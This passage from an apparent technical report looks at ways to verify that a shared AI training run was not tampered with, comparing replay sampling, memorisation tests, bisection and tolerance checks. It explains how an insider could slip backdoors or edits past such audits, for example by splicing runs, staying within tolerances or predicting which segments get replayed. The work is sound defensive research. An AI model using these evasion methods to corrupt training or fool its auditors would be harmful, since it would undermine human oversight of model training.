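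in-toto connects the records for several steps. The project first signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one and which files should pass between them. Each person or server then signs the hashes of the files it received and produced. If the reviewer signs off source code with hash A but the build server reports that it received hash B, the chain is broken. As Lins and colleagues explain, this lets a project assign every link to particular people and check for gaps between them.

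A plan of this kind could have caught the xz release package if it required a server to build the package from the repository. A signature alone would not have helped, because Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer and signed the malicious packages. Provenance would not have flagged the two test files either, because Jia Tan had added them openly. It shows who built a file and from what source, but a complete and accurate record can still describe malicious code that an authorised person wrote.

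If one state runs the build server in a joint project, its engineers might also use the signing key to sign a false record. Lins and colleagues recommend publishing each file's hash and source version in a transparency log, a public list of releases that others can monitor. The owner of a stolen key could then spot a release they had not made. If the owner is cheating, a partner can compile the source version named in the log and check whether the resulting file's hash matches the published one.

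### Hatta's definition for AI models

Hatta proposes extending reproducible builds from software to whole AI models. The data, code and settings take the place of source code, and the trained weights take the place of the binary. The proposal, which Hatta wrote with future self-improving systems in mind, has seven requirements:

1. The developer lists every input, including the exact data, the optimizer state at each checkpoint and a description of the software tools and hardware that others can check by hash.
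2. Training is deterministic. If that is impractical, the developer states how much numerical difference is acceptable and which statistical test decides.
3. The developer specifies the hardware and tools, or supplies libraries that remove the differences between them.
4. Third parties repeat the training, or at least run the model, and publish hashes of the results.
5. If the system changes itself, a signed log records each change, along with any data it generates for its own training.
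6. The changed system remains verifiable in the same way. Hatta calls this a research target that no existing design is known to meet.
7. The cost stays bearable, for example because developers start with small models and third parties repeat only a sample of the training.

This checklist requires more than existing standards of openness do. OPEN-1B suggests that the first two requirements are practical for a small model. Hatta does not test the requirements on a model.

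The fourth requirement is harder to carry over from ordinary software. Volunteers can recompile Debian's packages on a modest number of machines, but fully rebuilding a frontier model means paying for its training again. Hatta accepts that it is unrealistic to demand full reproducibility from most developers of trillion-parameter models. States that had already paid for a training run of that size could more easily afford to repeat part of it.

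For partners who distrust one another, the proposal's main weakness is that it does not require software tools to be rebuildable from source. It requires only a description of the tools that others can check by hash, so an engineer could alter a compiled library before the project recorded its hash and still meet the requirement. A joint project would need to require each partner to compile each library from reviewed source or, if the source is closed, to get its own copy from the maker.

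## How much of a run does a second party need to repeat?

Repeating a whole run costs about as much as the original training, so a partner would rather replay a sample of segments. How many segments the partner needs to replay to catch tampering depends on how much of the run the insider altered. A few dozen replays will very probably catch an insider who altered a tenth of the segments, but one who altered a single segment will probably escape unless the partner replays most of the run.

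### The chance of catching tampering

Suppose the record divides a run into $N$ segments and the engineer altered $m$ of them. The operator commits to the record, and a second party then picks $k$ segments at random and replays them. Assume that honest replays match bit for bit, so that replaying an altered segment always reveals the change. The second party can choose its segments in $\binom{N}{k}$ ways, and $\binom{N-m}{k}$ of those choices avoid every altered segment. The chance of catching the tampering is therefore

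$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Take a run with 10,000 segments, of which the second party replays 100. If the engineer altered one segment, the formula reduces to $k/N$, or 1%. If the engineer altered a hundred, the first pick misses them all with probability 9,900/10,000, the next with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on:

$$P = 1 - \frac{9900}{10000}\cdot\frac{9899}{9999}\cdots\frac{9801}{9901} \approx 0.636$$

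| Altered segments, out of 10,000 | Chance of catching one with 100 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 10% | about 2,590 |
| 100 | 64% | about 295 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 29 |

The top row is the worrying one for a joint project, because the second party would have to replay 9,900 of the 10,000 segments to have a 99% chance of catching a single altered one.

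An insider may need to alter only one segment. If the engineer edits the weights by hand between two steps, the segment containing the edit will fail a replay, but later segments will replay correctly because they start from checkpoints that already include the edit. In *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking fine-tuning by an outside company, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) also point out that a corrupted state can carry forward without making any later step invalid. The edit may affect the model for the rest of training, but it still counts as one segment in the formula.

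When tampering is more widespread, the chance of finding it depends much more on the number of replays than on the length of the run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes another auditing system for fine-tuning, gives the example of a computation with 1,000 blocks, 100 of them altered. Checking ten blocks at random has about a 65% chance of finding an altered one. Ten replays would give almost the same chance in a run with 10,000 segments if the engineer had altered 1,000.

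*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of calculation with experiments on small image and data models. The simulated cheats skipped the last 10%, 30% or 50% of training and filled in the missing checkpoints with copies of the last real one. The formula predicts that, with ten segments replayed, at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of these runs would pass. In the experiments, 31 to 49% passed when 10% of training was skipped, 2 to 4% when 30% was skipped, and none when 50% was skipped. Nearly all of the excess over the predicted 35% came from unlucky draws of the segments to replay.

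Shorter segments give the second party a better chance of finding tampering for the same amount of computing. Suppose the engineer tampers throughout one continuous hundredth of the run. If the record has 100 segments and the tampering fills one of them, replaying one segment at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If the record has 10,000 segments, the second party can replay 100 at random with the same amount of computing and has a 64% chance. However, the operator has to save more checkpoints, and shorter segments don't improve the chance if the engineer alters only a single step.

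Checking scattered steps takes extra work because each replay has to start from a saved checkpoint. In a 100-step test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every five steps and planned to check ten steps at random. Their program caught a false entry on the eighth check, after replaying 34 steps. That took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

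Partners who replay segments during the run could reveal when it is safe to tamper, even if they choose each segment only after the operator has committed to it. If they announce that they will replay 100 segments and have already chosen the hundredth by the middle of the run, the engineer knows that the second half won't be replayed and can tamper with it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving each segment an independent chance of selection, so that the engineer can't use past selections to predict later ones.

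### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

The idea of checking a run by replaying parts of it goes back to Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted a company to be able to prove that it had trained a model that someone else had stolen. The company would have a record of the training, and the thief would have only the finished weights. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and hashes of the data. The verifier then works as follows:

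1. It tests whether the starting weights look random. If the run began from an existing model, it asks for that model's proof as well.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. For each pass through the data, it replays the segments in which the weights moved furthest.
4. It accepts the record if each replay ends close enough to the saved checkpoint.

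Honest training usually moves the weights in small steps. A forger who wants to avoid most of the work has to jump from one set of weights to another, so the jump should appear among the largest movements.

This rule makes sense against a thief who wants to forge a record with little effort, but it is a poor defence against the engineer in the three-state project. The engineer's team has done nearly all the training honestly, and a small edit may not produce one of the largest movements. Other researchers also found ways to forge records that passed the original checks.

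Shavit adapted proof-of-learning for governments, which face a better-equipped opponent. A dishonest developer has the true record to work from and might use more computing power on a forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggested that developers commit to their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know which weights will result. They would also have to generate the starting weights from a short seed by a known method. Otherwise, a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each beginning with the weights the last one produced. Shavit left open the problem of designing a scheme that needs little computing power and is hard to fool.

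*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as a procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. With high probability, the verifier must accept a true record and reject any record that lists different data, even if the trainer used as much computing power as feasible to forge it.

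Their cheapest tests use the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just seen. For a piece of text $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W$, they measure

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the model's loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 3.0 on $d$, the score is 0.2. In an honest record, the average score for a segment's data is highest at the checkpoint saved right after that segment and then gradually falls. If someone invented the checkpoint or trained on other data, the peak will be missing.

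The verifier only has to run the model on samples of text, which takes much less computing than training it. When Choi and colleagues tested 1% of the data in every segment, they put the computing required at 1.3% of that used in the original training, not counting any replay of segments. They ran most of their experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and found the same pattern in other models with up to a billion parameters.

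The tests can show that a trainer left out data it claimed to have used, but they cannot reveal extra data, because the verifier does not know what the extra text is and so cannot measure whether the model has memorised it. Replaying the affected segment can reveal the addition. In one experiment, replay detected computer code mixed into a segment's web text when the code equalled just 5% of the segment's data. But the verifier has to choose that segment to replay, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being noticed. They also acknowledge that their method cannot detect inserted backdoors.

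Both schemes were designed when researchers expected hardware noise to prevent exact repetition. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues wrote that a verifier could not reproduce an entire training sequence, and even PyTorch's deterministic settings did not give them matching weights. Verifiers therefore had to accept small differences, which could hide small changes. By 2026 exact replays had become practical in several settings. Xia and colleagues, for example, repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. They used the same type of chip and the same software for the training and the replay.

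An exact replay would expose one extra document in a segment, or a change to a single weight, but it does not change the odds of picking the tampered segment. The memorisation tests may still be worth running on the segments that nobody replays, since they take little enough compute to cover the whole run.

Researchers also have not ruled out forgeries designed to fool partial replays. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, includes partial replay in one of six proposed layers of verification. It lists detecting code and data built to fool partial replay as a problem that still needs research.

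### Checking the joins between segments

If segments are replayed separately, a dishonest operator could pass the check by joining parts of two runs. Suppose it trains one model only on the agreed data, and another on secret data first and then on agreed data for the last 4,000 segments. It submits the first 6,000 segments of the first run, followed by the last 4,000 of the second. Every segment is genuine and would pass a replay, but the finished model learned from secret data in the earlier segments that the operator left out.

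The partners can close this gap by comparing hashes to confirm that each segment ends with the checkpoint that starts the next, that the first segment starts from the agreed weights, and that the last ends with the delivered model. Nguyen and colleagues found that their own protocol did not require these matches, so someone could have cheated by submitting segments from one run with the model from another. Comparing hashes requires no training, so the partners can check all 10,000 joins between segments instead of a sample.

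After this check, the operator can only hide the splice inside a segment. It might claim that ordinary training led from the clean run's checkpoint to the other run's checkpoint. A replay of that segment would fail, but a random sample of 100 segments would include it only 1% of the time. However, two separately trained models usually have very different weights. When Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs, the weights moved much further at the join than in the neighbouring segments. The later checkpoints also showed no memorization of the data from before the join.

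An operator could disguise the jump by inventing a series of checkpoints that move gradually from one model to the other. Each step would be smaller, but there would be more false segments that a replay could expose. The invented checkpoints also failed the memorisation tests, because no training had produced them.

Some joins will not match even when no one has tampered with the run. When the Marin team switched architecture during its 32-billion-parameter run, for example, the state before the change could not have had the same hash as the state after. The partners would have to save the program that made such a conversion and rerun it themselves. They should do this every time, because a conversion gives an insider a legitimate reason to rewrite every weight in the model.

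### Choosing which segments to replay

Partners can improve their odds of catching tampering by repeating the segments where an insider is most likely to act. Late segments deserve extra attention because less training follows them, so an edit has less time to fade. Restarts do too, because the machines reload the whole training state from files that somebody could have replaced. So do changes to the data mix, which bring in new documents and often new code. An unusually large change in the weights is another reason to check a segment, as it was in the splicing experiment.

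Concentrating replays on these places makes tampering elsewhere harder to catch. Suppose the second party uses half of its 100 replays on the last 500 segments and half on the other 9,500. Its chance of catching a single alteration in the last 500 rises from 1% to 10%, but its chance of catching one earlier falls from 1% to about 0.5%. If the engineer knows about this plan, the earlier segments become more attractive to tamper with.

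Xia and colleagues measured how much can go wrong when auditors guess badly about which steps to check. Their method ranks steps by how sharply the loss changed and how far the weights moved. It draws about 80% of its checks from the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest from all remaining steps. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model, with five of 200 training steps altered.

When the altered steps used a learning rate four times too high, the unusual group contained three of the five altered steps in each of three runs. The method needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, compared with 74 for purely random choice. When the altered steps skipped their updates, the group contained none of them in two runs and one in the third. The method needed 92 checks in each of those two runs, which is worse than random choice, and 33 in the third.

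Audit times followed the same pattern. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, targeting made audits 49% and 67% shorter for two versions of the learning-rate attack, but 38% longer for skipped updates. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps they had altered. A real auditor would not have this information.

The loss figures in such a ranking come from the operator, who could smooth them to avoid attention. The partners would be safer using signs they can check themselves, such as the distance between saved checkpoints or the date new data arrived. They could replay every segment that contains a restart or a data change, if there are few enough, and spread a substantial share of the remaining replays at random over the whole run. The random replays are the only ones whose chance of catching tampering does not depend on guessing the insider's plan.

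### Settling a disagreement

Suppose a second state repeats the entire run and gets different weights. A third state wants to know which result is wrong but does not have enough chips to train the model itself. It can referee the dispute by bisection, which finds the source of the disagreement by repeatedly halving the stretch of training that must contain it.

In a run of 100,000 steps, both parties begin from the same state and finish with different ones. They give the referee hashes of their states after step 50,000. If the hashes match, the referee looks at the second half, and if they differ, it looks at the first. Either way, the parties agree at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree at its end. After ten rounds, the stretch is fewer than 100 steps long. Since

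$$2^{16} = 65{,}536 < 100{,}000 < 131{,}072 = 2^{17}$$

it takes at most 17 rounds to find one step that both parties started from the same state and finished with different results.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this approach from earlier work on ordinary computer programs. Most of the team worked at Gensyn, which later trained OPEN-1B. Hashes are tiny, so Verde sends many at once instead of halving the disputed stretch each round. With 100 hashes per round, three rounds shrink that stretch from 100,000 steps to 1,000, then to 10, and then to one.

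The parties may have to repeat some training to produce the more closely spaced hashes. This adds less than 1.1% to the original computation with 100 saved checkpoints, and less than 6% with 20. OPEN-1B's record already has a hash for every step, so a dispute over that run would need no repeated training at this stage.

A single step of a large model is still a lot of work, so Verde also searches within it. Each party lists the step's operations in an agreed order, with a hash of the numbers that went into each operation and the numbers that came out. The referee finds the first entry that differs and settles the dispute in one of three ways:

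- If the parties used different operations, the referee checks which one belongs in the agreed model.
- If their inputs differ, it traces them back to the checkpoint or earlier result that both parties had accepted.
- If the operation and inputs match but the outputs differ, it does that one calculation itself.

The parties cannot change their account partway through a dispute, because the hash of each training step is the root of a Merkle tree built from its operations. Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They published timings for the reproducible arithmetic but not for a complete dispute. At the time, the arithmetic worked only on single GPUs with 32-bit numbers, although OPEN-1B later used it on 48 GPUs.

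Bisection saves work for the referee but not for the second party, which must already have repeated the run to know that the results differ. It also works within a single segment. If a 100,000-step run has 10,000 segments of ten steps each, four rounds of halving are enough to find the disputed step in a segment.

The method guarantees a correct result only if at least one party computed honestly and honest parties always get identical bits. If two dishonest parties submit different weights, the referee will show that one of them is wrong and accept the other's result, which is also wrong. If they submit the same false weights, the referee has no dispute to settle. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend using parties that are unlikely to collude and do not rely on the same data centre.

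## What can hide when a replay need only match approximately?

Exact matching slows the whole training run. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, deterministic training with their record-keeping took 13.4% longer than ordinary training on texts of up to 512 tokens, and 49.9% longer on texts of up to 2,048. Nearly all the delay came from the deterministic kernels. Exact replay on another maker's chips also needs special arithmetic.

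Many verification schemes let the original run use ordinary software and accept a replay whose result is close enough to the original. Tampering can go undetected if its effect on the result stays within the tolerance, which is the difference these schemes accept as harmless numerical noise.

### Too tight and too loose

If the tolerance is too tight, it rejects honest runs, and if it is too loose, it admits tampering. SciCheck, the system that Nguyen and colleagues tested on small models, made both mistakes. Its replays measure the error in a segment as

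$$e = \frac{\text{distance between the replayed and recorded final weights}}{\text{distance the weights moved during the replay}}$$

An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an error of 1 means the recorded result differs from the replay by as much as the weights changed over the whole segment. The verifier first replays segments of its own honest run and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds.

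For one type of image classifier, whose arithmetic was not repeatable, this rule gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's run. In one simulated cheat, the trainer stopped 35 steps into a 50-step segment. The segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. The check also wrongly rejected about 3% of that classifier's honest runs.

Partners could instead calculate how large rounding errors can get. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, compared calculated limits with measured ones for running a finished model, which is simpler than training. Suppose a chip adds $n$ numbers and each rounding changes a result by at most a fraction $u$. The error in the total is then at most about

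$$n\,u \times (\text{sum of the numbers, ignoring signs})$$

For a sum of 10,000 numbers in single precision, the worst-case limit on rounding error is about 0.06% of the sum. Rounding errors partly cancel, so a statistical version of the limit replaces $n$, the count of numbers added, with $4\sqrt{n}$. This version is 25 times tighter in this example and holds at least 99.93% of the time. The differences that Yao and colleagues measured between four types of GPU were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case limits for language models.

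They then tested each kind of limit by making small changes inside a model to try to alter the word it predicted without exceeding the limit. On an 8-billion-parameter model, up to 12.6% of attacks succeeded under the worst-case limits and up to 2.4% under the statistical ones. None succeeded under the measured limits, even when these were three times as loose. The measured limits also raised no false alarms in 1,000 tests without an attack, but there is no proof that they would hold for a new chip or an unusual input. The worst-case limits come with a proof, but they leave an attacker more room to make changes.

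### What a single distance leaves out

Proof-of-learning and similar early schemes judged a replay by one number, the distance between two sets of weights. Forged records later passed such checks, and producing them took less computation than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how optimization works in deep learning.

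These checks limit how far the recorded weights may lie from the replayed ones, but not in which direction or in which weights. Suppose a model has 100 weights. In an honest replay, each is off by 1 unit because of hardware noise. In a tampered run, 99 are off by 0.1 and one is off by 9.9. The distances are almost the same:

$$\sqrt{100 \times 1^2} = 10 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{99 \times 0.1^2 + 9.9^2} \approx 9.95$$

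A checker that allows a distance of 10 would accept the second result, even though one weight has moved nearly ten times as far as any weight did in the honest replay. In a model with billions of weights, harmless noise can add up to a large total distance. If the checker allows that much, an insider could concentrate the change in a few weights.

Xia and colleagues also warn that an attacker can accumulate small changes from one segment to the next. If random noise moves the weights by one unit in each of 10,000 segments, most of it cancels, and the total drift is about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ units. Changes of the same size that all point the same way would add up to 10,000 units, and every segment would still pass. These figures are rough, because training may shrink or magnify either kind of drift.

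### Comparing behaviour, single steps and statistics

One alternative is to base the tolerance on honest participants' results. In RTTD, a method developed by Jia and colleagues, one cloud company trains the whole model and several others repeat parts of the training. The client hides parts of test images and compares how each pair of models' answers change. The distances between honestly trained models form a tight cluster, so the client can identify a dishonest company when its model doesn't fit the cluster.

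When Jia and colleagues compared weights instead of behaviour, attackers could escape detection by keeping their changes to the weights small. Comparing behaviour worked even against attackers who knew which images the client would use.

The main experiments simulated 16 companies at a time, including eight malicious ones that each had their own backdoor or trigger. RTTD's success rate of 99.6% means that it correctly classified 239 of the 240 companies, honest and malicious combined. It flagged all 120 malicious companies and wrongly flagged one honest company.

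RTTD needed about six honest companies to stay more than 95% accurate. Jia and colleagues also tried it with only three companies by giving each the same job five times. This exposed a single malicious company that returned the same backdoored model every time. But colluding attackers form their own tight cluster, and the method becomes unreliable when there are at least as many of them as honest participants, so two colluding states in the three-state project could make the third look guilty.

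Sending 5% of a run to 15 other companies also adds 75% to the cost of training. The measure of behaviour works only for models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no equivalent for models that generate text. When the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold, even the honest models differed so much that RTTD could no longer find their cluster.

Shorter replays leave less room for differences that arise without tampering. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method for checking language models one training step at a time. An auditor loads the checkpoint from just before the step, runs the same batch and updates only the model's last layer or last few layers. The auditor then measures the distance between its version of those layers and the trainer's. Within a step, the gradients for the last layers do not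 depend on the updates to earlier layers, so the auditor can skip much of the work. The check was up to three times as fast as the training step.

Seddik and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. When a tenth of the examples in a batch were poisoned, checking the last layer alone was enough to detect the tampering in three of the models. In the fourth, the auditor had to check a few more layers unless half the batch was poisoned. The researchers report how far tampered steps diverged from honest ones, but not how often a fixed threshold would reject an honest step.

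The method has a large gap for a project worried about insiders. The auditor never compares the earlier layers, so an engineer could edit them directly during the step without affecting the check's result. The method also requires the trainer and auditor to have identical hardware, and partners who can arrange that may be able to demand an exact match instead.

SciCheck combines its replays with a statistical test. The verifier trains a reference model and records about 15 statistics at every step. One of them, the effective signal, measures how much of the gradient points in a consistent direction:

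$$\eta = \frac{\bar{g}^2}{\bar{g}^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the average of the gradient's entries and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If an attacker reverses the sign of a fraction $s$ of the entries, $\eta$ falls to about $(1-2s)^2$ of its value in an honest run. Reversing 30% of the entries reduces $\eta$ to about 16% of that value, which is easy to spot.

However, the trainer supplies these statistics and can copy them from honest training. When Nguyen and colleagues tested such records, their statistical detectors did little better than chance. The random replays caught nearly all the tampering that SciCheck found. SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or poisoned training data, but it also rejected 0 to 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. Because of the reference run, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the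 model. None of the models had more than about 500,000 parameters, and none of the simulated attackers adapted to the checks.

### OVIG: a limit for every size of difference

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, replace the single distance with a whole series of limits. Their system is meant for a company that pays someone else to fine-tune a model and wants to check the work on different chips. It works as follows:

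1. Before the real run, someone trains honestly for a short time and replays the training on several types of GPU. Su and colleagues used ten, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.
2. After each replay, they calculate the gradient at the replayed weights and again at the recorded weights, using the same batch. They note the largest difference for each entry in the gradient.
3. They sort these differences by size and record the values at 23 percentiles, from the smallest 1% up to the maximum. Multiplying the values by three gives the boundary. A second boundary limits each difference as a proportion of the gradient.
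4. The trainer carries out the real run and commits to its checkpoints.
5. A committee replays randomly chosen segments. It accepts a segment only if the differences stay within both boundaries at every percentile.

The same rule would catch the tampering in the 100-weight example if those numbers were differences between gradients. The honest differences were all 1, so the boundary would be 3 at every percentile. The tampered result would fail because its maximum difference is 9.9.

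OVIG compares gradients because two equally large changes to the weights can have very different effects. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, a change of the same size produces a gradient difference 100 times as large in the sharper direction. The check is therefore most sensitive to changes that strongly affect the loss on the batch used to compute the gradients.

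Su and colleagues first tested four kinds of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, secretly using less precise numbers and altering the training data. They tried each on a language model, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. OVIG rejected every tampered segment. The typical difference ranged from about 700 to 2.4 million times the boundary.

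The harder test used an attacker who knew the boundary and made the largest change that would still pass. The attacker picked 100 borderline cases for each model and tried to replace the correct answer with the runner-up. With no check, this worked in 86 cases on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and in all 100 on each of the two classifiers. Under OVIG, the attacker could still tamper a little without being caught, but not enough to change any of the chosen answers.

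Su and colleagues then gave the attacker the same goal against older methods. A check based on the distance between weights did worse as the replayed segments got longer:

| Model | Weight distance, segments of 1 step | Weight distance, segments of 2,000 steps | OVIG, either length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 2% | 11% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 0% |

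*Share of attacks that changed the chosen answer*

On Qwen3-4B, 86% of attacks got past the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues, the same share as with no check, and 64% got past RTTD. Each older method therefore failed in at least one setting. Su and colleagues built their own versions of the rival tests rather than reproducing the complete systems, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The attack also targeted particular answers, whereas RTTD's original tests used backdoors with triggers.

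Honest replays rarely failed. Before Su and colleagues applied the safety factor of three, at most 0.433% of honest steps fell outside the boundary. With the safety factor, OVIG wrongly rejected at most 11 of 1,000 segments, which happened when it was calibrated on mathematics problems and then checked a run on general instructions. In most other combinations, it wrongly rejected one segment or none.

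Even a rate of 1.1% would cause trouble in an audit with many replays. If errors are independent, the chance that an honest run fails at least one of 100 replays is

$$1 - (1 - 0.011)^{100} \approx 67\%$$

At 0.1% per segment, it would still be about 10%. States would need a way to investigate a failed replay before accusing anyone. They should also calibrate on the same data and settings as the real run.

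In a projected run of a million steps, having a five-member committee check 5% of the run in segments of 2,000 steps added 14.3% to the computing. Checking 10% added 28.4%. These figures leave out the initial calibration and come from a run that trained only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. Long segments cut the stored evidence from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes.

Su and colleagues say that OVIG targets only deviations that show up in the gradients. This limit is important for backdoors because the committee calculates the gradients on an ordinary training batch, and a change that matters only when a rare trigger appears might barely affect them. Attacks on the optimizer state are also outside the system's scope, although frontier developers use optimizers that depend on that state. The main attack lasted only 100 steps, so it provides little evidence of how far permitted changes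 could accumulate over a long run.

OVIG also assumes that most committee members are honest and that the trainer cares about money. In the example with 5% of the run checked, a deposit of about $493 is supposed to make cheating unprofitable. Losing that much would not deter a state that wanted a backdoor in another government's model.

### How this compares with exact matching

| Method | What it needs | Honest work wrongly rejected | Cost in the tests |
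|---|---|---|---|
| RTTD (Jia and colleagues) | About six honest parties and no collusion | 1 of 120 honest companies | Each repeated stretch costs as much as the original, for every extra company |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps (Seddik and colleagues) | Identical hardware | Not reported | As little as a third of the time of each step checked |
| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | An honest verifier with its own reference run | 0–4.4% of runs | 1.5–2.3 times a retraining |
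| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Honest calibration and an honest committee majority | At most 1.1% of segments | 14.3% extra when checking 5% of the run |
| Exact replay (Xia and colleagues) | Matching hardware and software, with deterministic training | None in 2,100 steps | 13.4–49.9% longer training for a 7-billion-parameter model, plus the replays |

None of the four approximate methods comes with a proof that tampering within its tolerance is harmless. The evidence for them comes from tests against particular attacks. A proof can establish how likely a random sample is to include a tampered segment, but not that the check will then detect the tampering.

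Exact matching also relies on measurement, because only testing can show that a complicated training system repeats itself exactly. If the engineers miss a source of variation, an exact check raises a false alarm. A badly set tolerance in an approximate check can either raise false alarms or let tampering through. This is a strong reason to prefer exact matching when the partners distrust one another.

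The choice also affects who does the extra work. Deterministic kernels slow the whole original run, while OVIG lets the trainer use ordinary software and leaves most of the extra work to the checkers. Su and colleagues calculate that exact replay would need 4.75 times as much additional computing as OVIG and about 1,149 times as much storage, but their figures are for the early method that logs rounding decisions. Partners with identical chips and deterministic software do not need those logs, and the 2% slowdown listed for NVIDIA's training library suggests that exact replay could add much less overhead for them.

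A joint project that controls its own software could use exact replay on matching chips for most of its checks. It could also replay a few segments approximately on another maker's chips, which would reveal a flaw in the first maker's chips only if the flaw's effect exceeded the tolerance. Approximate checks would also be the main option for a model that the partners had already trained with ordinary software, if someone had kept the checkpoints and data.

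## Can post-training be re-run independently from a shared base model?

The three states in the joint project could train one base model together, and then each could post-train it in its own data centre. They might all replay one agreed recipe and compare results, or each might write its own recipe. Either way, no state would have to rely on another's engineers for the stage that most directly shapes what the model says and refuses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. An insider who wants the model to write insecure code would have good reason to tamper with this stage.

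The plan looks attractive partly because post-training has usually been a much smaller job than pretraining. That is still true of many projects, but no longer of the leading developers. In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis still described their spending on reinforcement learning as generally small beside pretraining. The firm later estimated that between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55% (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*).

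These shares cover everything the companies run, including experiments and abandoned attempts, so they do not give the split for any one model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most of this spending goes to other work. However, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, the software firm Cursor disclosed that for one model, Composer 1.5, it used more computing power on reinforcement learning than had gone into pretraining the base.

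Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes it gets 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints, the same amount of arithmetic takes twice as many chip-hours. Partners who only want a model that follows instructions could afford to repeat its post-training several times, but for a frontier coding agent, repeating post-training may cost more than repeating pretraining.

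### Fine-tuning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on example answers. The data is fixed before training starts, so a second party can replay this stage just as it would replay pretraining. Xia and colleagues replayed this stage exactly.

Preference training adds judgements. A person or a model compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. One common method then trains a separate reward model to predict these choices. If it gives the chosen answer a score of $r_c$ and the rejected one $r_r$, its loss is

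$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) \qquad\qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2 and the other 1. If the judge preferred the higher-scoring answer, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If an insider has swapped the label, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient on the scores 2.7 times as large.

Nobody can recreate such labels by asking the judges again, because people don't always make the same choice twice. The record therefore needs both answers, which one the judge chose, who the judge was and the instructions the judge followed. With those saved, this stage can also be replayed like pretraining. A replay would reuse a swapped label without detecting it, so the partners might also ask their own staff to judge a random sample of the pairs without seeing the recorded choices.

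### When the model writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning generates much of its training data during the run. Each update changes the model that generates the next rollouts, so a tiny difference at any point can change everything after it.

The model picks each token at random, using the probabilities it has calculated. Suppose the word "yes" has a probability of 0.50001 on one machine and 0.49999 on another, and both machines draw the random number 0.50000. Only the first machine will output "yes". The rest of the answer, its score and the resulting update may then differ too. If the update differs, a slightly different model generates all the rollouts from the next step on.

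In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly such differences spread. They ran the same calculation twice, but changed one number at the start of the second run by the smallest possible amount. On the tokens that followed, the two runs' probabilities differed 69 to 91% as much as those of two separate programs.

Differences of this size arise all the time in ordinary text generation. The machines process requests together in batches of varying size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how kernels split up their sums, and therefore how they round. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick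 the most likely token.

PyTorch's *Introducing torchforge* describes some systems that alternate between generating rollouts and training, and others that do both at once. When a system does both at once, a rollout may come from weights that are several steps old. Repeating such a run requires a record of which weights generated each rollout and the order in which finished rollouts reached the optimizer.

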